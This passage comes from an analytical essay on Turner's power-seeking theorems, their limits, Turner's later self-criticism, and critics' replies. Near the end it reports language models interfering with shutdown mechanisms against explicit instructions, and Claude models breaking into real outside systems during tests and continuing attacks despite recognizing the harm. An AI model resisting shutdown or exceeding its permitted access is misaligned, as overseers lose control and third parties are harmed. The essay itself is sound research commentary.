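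Turner calls this argument informal, and he doesn't prove its conclusion. To apply Theorem 4.29, he would have to describe the world as an MDP and show that the outcomes available with more money contain a copy of those available with less, not just that there are more of them. The theorem also only covers where an agent ends up. It doesn't show that taking resources from other people is the best way to get there, or that an agent would still seek more once it had enough for its goal.

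Elsewhere in the dissertation, Turner is less careful to separate proof from prediction. He predicts in the introduction that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He writes in the abstract that the theorems suggest an agent "would very probably resist correction", since most agent goals conflict with people's.

### What the model leaves out

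The theorems about optimal policies assume that the world has finitely many states and that the agent can observe all of them. In most real tasks, the agent can't observe everything. Turner supervised junior researchers who extended the definitions to partly hidden worlds, but they proved power-seeking tendencies only in a toy environment. The theorems allow actions to have random results, but the proofs require one part of the world to be an exact copy of another. If the results are irregular, it may be only an approximate copy.

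The definition of POWER doesn't guarantee that optimal policies seek it, and sometimes they tend not to. Turner gives an example in which an agent can go north, to a state with POWER 0.75, or north-east, to a state with POWER 0.67. After going north, the agent can still end up doing anything it could have done after going north-east, and more. But north is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn rewards, because it is a detour for the other goals. POWER is an average over goals, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many. The result is different when two actions lead to entirely separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Then, for an agent that maximizes average reward, the action with more outcomes tends both to be optimal and to seek POWER. Turner thinks such choices are common in worlds with irreversible actions.

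POWER also counts things that an agent could do only if it knew how. Some policy would have any reader buy a winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Turner therefore defines a second version, which replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows about. Suppose a door leads to valuable outcomes, but only one of an astronomically large number of actions would reach them. Going through the door raises POWER in the original sense but leaves a real agent able to achieve less.

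For concerns about AI, the most important omission is other people. The MDPs have one decision-maker, and anyone else is part of the environment. An agent can gain POWER without taking anything from anyone, for example by learning where the exits are. Turner and his co-authors write that they don't yet understand formally whether or when an agent that seeks POWER tends to disempower others. Turner had supervised initial work on this question by the time he finished the dissertation.

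### Counting goals that nobody would choose

"Most reward functions" refers to a count that weights every member of an orbit equally, not to the probability that an AI system will have one of those goals. If a hundred designers all want the diamond, all hundred agents will choose from box A, even though four of the six assignments favor box B. Turner acknowledges in a note that designers may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. In the chapter itself, he adds that they usually try to specify a good reward function.

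The vase room has 49 states, and the designers' obvious rule gives a reward of 1 to two of them, being on the far tile with the vase whole and being there with it broken. There are 1,176 ways to choose two states out of 49, so the orbit has 1,176 members. Only 24 of them place both rewards on the same tile. The rest are rules such as "be at the door if the vase is whole, or in the left corner if it is broken", which few people would write. A behavior could therefore be optimal under most rules in the orbit but under none of the 24 sensible ones.

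The fifth chapter addresses this by letting users of the theorem restrict the parameters to a plausible set. The count then covers only the part of each orbit inside that set, and each permutation must turn a plausible parameter into another plausible one. This restriction can weaken the result. If everybody agrees that the spade is worth 0, only two rows of the card table remain, one for each box, and the guarantee falls from 2:1 to 1:1. If everybody values the diamond most, no permitted swap leads to box B, so there is no guarantee.

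The result can also stay strong when the set of plausible goals is restricted. If the only plausible goals are the 25 tile goals from the earlier shutdown example, swapping one tile for another always produces another plausible goal, and all but one still make staying on optimal. But this set leaves out any goal that rewards the robot for letting people switch it off, and designers who were worried about shutdown would try to write that kind of goal.

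## Do the power-seeking results apply to trained AI systems?

The theorem behind the card example requires only that changing an agent's parameters can redirect its choice, not that the agent choose well. Turner can therefore use it to reason about trained systems, whose policies are rarely optimal. He argues in the fifth chapter of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that better training methods are more retargetable. If he is right, more of the reward functions people could use will produce power-seeking agents as training methods improve.

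### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner's example is an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is notoriously hard for AI because it rarely gives any reward. Turner imagines training an agent on a reward that depends only on the items it is carrying after 1,000 steps, with a separate weight for each kind of item, and asks whether the trained agent will leave the first room. The parameter is the set of four weights, and the outcome is where the agent ends up.

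DQN, an influential early algorithm for training game-playing networks, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the weights are. Making swords more valuable than keys has no effect, because the agent never reaches a sword. DQN therefore can't be retargeted away from the first room.

Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword, and every item has a different positive weight. Turner reasons that if the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so the agent would leave to get the sword if their weights were swapped. This argument is more complicated than necessary, because he also lets the agent carry both items. Together they are always worth more than the key alone, so an agent that made full use of what it had explored would leave under any positive weighting. Turner expects Go-Explore, an algorithm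 designed for games like this one, to be even more retargetable. For an agent that always finds the best reachable set of items, and with negative weights allowed, he proves that each orbit has at least three times as many weightings that favor leaving as favor staying.

Turner reasoned from how well each algorithm explores, rather than training agents on these rewards, and then generalized. Researchers want algorithms that can train an agent to do whatever they reward, whether that is standing still at the start of a game or finishing it. An algorithm that can train both behaviors is more useful than one that can train only the first, and also more retargetable. Turner wrote in 2022 that training an agent to maximize reward in the real world was not yet dangerous, because no such agent could learn the complex behavior needed to keep its designers from switching it off. He concluded that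 once training methods were good enough, trained agents would tend to seek power.

### Actions and outcomes

An agent's tendency to seek power also depends on whether its parameters redirect it toward different actions or different outcomes. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose every other action leads to death. If the reward depends only on the first action, each orbit has at least four times as many reward functions that favor the other actions as favor the ladder, so most reward functions lead to death. If the reward depends on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, most reward functions favor the ladder, because a living agent can reach far more screens than a dead one.

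Turner lists three cases in which his results are not worrying or do not apply:

- The AI is aligned with human interests. People might want a robot mapmaker to protect itself from deactivation, for example.
- The AI's decision-making is not retargetable.
- Its decision-making is retargetable over actions but not over final outcomes. Turner considers this less dangerous, but also less useful.

Turner doesn't list the possibility that a trained agent has goals unrelated to its reward function, although he does limit his prediction to policies that optimize the reward they were trained on. He soon came to think this condition was the theory's main weakness.

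### What reward does to a network

In 2022, the year he finished the dissertation, Turner argued in the essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that reward is a tool for changing a network, and that we shouldn't assume the network will pursue it. After an agent acts, the training algorithm uses the reward to decide how much to adjust the network, making actions like the rewarded ones more likely. If a robot gets a reward for picking up trash, training strengthens whatever computations led it to notice the trash, approach it and put it away. The robot may end up with a habit of tidying without seeking reward at all.

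DQN's failure in the first room shows why this matters for the theorems. An optimal policy depends on the reward for a sword in a distant room, but a trained network doesn't if the agent never reached the sword in training, because that reward never contributed to any adjustment. Two reward functions that differ only in places the agent never visits will train the same agent. So swapping two rewards can change which policy is optimal without changing the trained agent.

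Turner later said he should have made clear at the start that the essay was about model-free policy gradient algorithms, which adjust a network's behavior directly without using a model of the world to plan.

He then began to criticize his own papers. When he announced the retargetability paper, he wrote that the earlier paper on optimal policies made the mistake of treating reward as the agent's goal "super strongly", and that the new paper made it less. On 16 May 2023 he added a note to his blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, which explains the earlier theory. He called the post beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", and warned that it could harm readers' intuitions. Years earlier, a commenter had told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. The commenter knew almost nothing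 about the optimal policy for StarCraft, but could still predict that an AI trained to play it would not take over the world. Turner disagreed at the time, but later called this a serious error that had made his work much less useful.

In March 2024 he went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which mainly disputes the argument that training will probably produce a "scheming" AI, one that hides its real goals, because so many different goals would lead an AI to scheme. He quotes an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A vast number of functions fit all 992 answers, and nearly all of those functions get most other sums wrong. If the most common kind of function were the most likely result of training, the network would fail on new problems, but networks trained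 this way do learn to add.

Turner's theorems count reward functions that designers might choose, not functions that a network might learn. But a forecast based on either count assumes that the most common outcome among the possibilities is also the most likely. Turner makes this connection in a footnote, where he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites both of his power-seeking papers. He also says that he misdirected thousands of hours to proving the theorems.

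In October 2024, Turner was proud of the 281 theorems in his dissertation but sometimes fantasized about retracting the paper on optimal policies so that it would stop misleading people. He had also become less pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment since writing the dissertation, where he put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%.

### Does the retargetability paper escape the objection?

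Turner thought the retargetability paper was more likely to apply to real systems, because its main theorem assumes only that the agent is retargetable, not that it wants reward. In the published version, he and Tadepalli speculate that training with different rewards would give an agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) quotes this passage and objects that it goes well beyond what Turner and Tadepalli proved.

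He is right about the gap. To apply the theorem to a large network, someone would have to show that whenever a reward function trains the network to accept shutdown, swapping its rewards in a suitable way would train the network to resist. Turner can show something like this for the key and the sword because he assumes that the agent will take the best items it knows how to reach. Nobody can yet predict so exactly how changing the reward would change a language model's goals. The theorem therefore applies more widely in principle, but its conditions are hard to check in the cases people care about.

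### Replies to Turner

The blog post *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrower version of Turner's claim, that current reinforcement learning doesn't *necessarily* produce a system that acts to maximize its reward. But it adds that the people who build AI do aim for high reward. This supports part of the argument in the dissertation's fifth chapter. If researchers keep the methods that earn the most reward on their chosen tasks, trained agents will increasingly behave as if reward were their goal, at least in situations like those in training.

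Commenters on Turner's 2024 essay raised other objections. One pointed out that programs like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, do optimize directly, because they search ahead for the moves that lead to the best results. The commenter expected future AI to develop in this direction and thought most of the danger lay there. Turner answered that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, still played extremely well without its search, and that direct optimization had not worked at scale. Another commenter argued that an agent that tampered with its reward signal during training would earn a very high reward, so training would strongly reinforce the tampering. An agent that understood where its reward came from might then start to pursue reward deliberately.

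Turner's essay excludes training that is meant to make an AI agentic, or able to pursue goals on its own. When a commenter described a long course of training in which an AI is rewarded for results until it can pursue goals in many situations, Turner agreed that this might well be dangerous. "You train for agency, you might well get agency," he wrote, though he did not think it would lead to disaster by default. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so his exception covers many of the systems people worry about.

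The power-seeking argument can apply even to an agent that doesn't want reward. A robot that has learned to want clean floors can't clean them after someone switches it off. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár developed this idea in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider all the goals that are consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that it learns one of them. Training leaves open how the agent values situations it has never encountered, so Turner's kind of argument can still be applied to those situations. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation.

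This answers the objection that reward isn't the agent's goal, but not the objection to counting. Many goals may fit the training data, just as many functions fit the 992 addition problems. To say which goal an agent is *likely* to learn, we need to know which goals training favors.

### From POWER to disempowering people

Thorstad's objections apply even to agents that optimize a goal perfectly. Turner and his co-authors conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad replies that their theorems mostly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. He argues that resisting shutdown would make an agent harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but that this is no reason to think it would try. Seeking POWER is no reason either, because it only means getting into a better position to achieve goals. An agent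 could do that to help people, drink green tea or save the whales.

Thorstad also shows how easily the count can change. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the rest of the world has three where the agent can stay, then for any reward function that gives every state a different value, 97% of the reward functions in its orbit have their best state in Dreamland. A patient agent would therefore go there under most reward functions.

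If real agents would behave this way, designers could remove the threat by giving them a Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because they would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then we can't predict much about their behavior from the number of states. The same problem would apply to the original argument, in which most goals favor avoiding shutdown because it is only one state among many. The theorem predicts this result, so Dreamland doesn't refute it. But the example shows that what "most" goals favor can depend on how we divide the world into states, and that forecasting what agents will do requires information about what they actually value.

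Thorstad's last objection is to the swaps themselves. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values helping most. Of the 24 ways to rearrange his values among these four options, 18 would make him prefer a crime. But his upbringing was never likely to give him a random arrangement, so this doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out as he did. He thinks training an intelligent AI would also make some arrangements much more likely than others.

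To support this, he points to the moral understanding of language models. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model doesn't interpret instructions as crudely as the machines in older thought experiments, but weaker evidence about what a model would do as an agent during a task.

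Thorstad reports that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in "Instrumental Divergence", assumes very little about an agent's goals and finds only a few general tendencies: to preserve options, to preserve current goals and to leave less of the future to chance. Gallow agrees with Turner about preserving options, but he argues that disempowering humans might *reduce* an agent's options, for instance by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

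In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals contains at least "an element of truth" but may not help much with prediction. Without knowing an agent's goals, we can't always tell which of two options gives it more power. For example, a ship is more useful than a laboratory for some purposes and less useful for others. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If so, the theory is less useful for predicting the modest choices that current systems face than for predicting behavior in the extreme cases that worried Turner.

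### Evidence from language models

Researchers could test the theorems directly by training copies of the same network on many rearrangements of one reward function and counting how many learn to avoid shutdown. The best-known experiments on language models instead test whether existing models will resist shutdown to finish a task.

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, of the nonprofit Palisade Research, tested whether language models resist being shut down in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that continuing would lead to a shutdown. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism. In the most extreme case, a model did so in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The rate depended heavily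 on the wording and placement of the instructions.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment in 2025. They suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since the models were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated explicitly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. This counts against the idea that the models valued survival for its own sake, but instrumental convergence doesn't require that, because a model that stays on only to finish its math problems is still using survival as a means.

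The experiment's results resemble Turner's prediction, though they don't test his theorems. The experimenters varied the instructions, which we could treat as parameters in the sense of the retargetability paper, but they didn't compare all the rearrangements of any set of goals. The models may also have learned ways of dealing with obstacles from the great deal of human writing they were trained on, for reasons unrelated to how many outcomes survival makes available.

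Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes more serious incidents, but they bear less directly on the theorems. Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after being told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide their actions. Access to computer systems is a kind of power, but gaining it was also the task the models had been given, so we can't infer that they would have sought it for most other goals.

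The incidents are more relevant to Thorstad's argument that moral understanding will restrain advanced AI. In Anthropic's rerun of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking despite recognizing the likely harm. It put its assigned task ahead of avoiding that harm, which didn't require a goal of gaining power.
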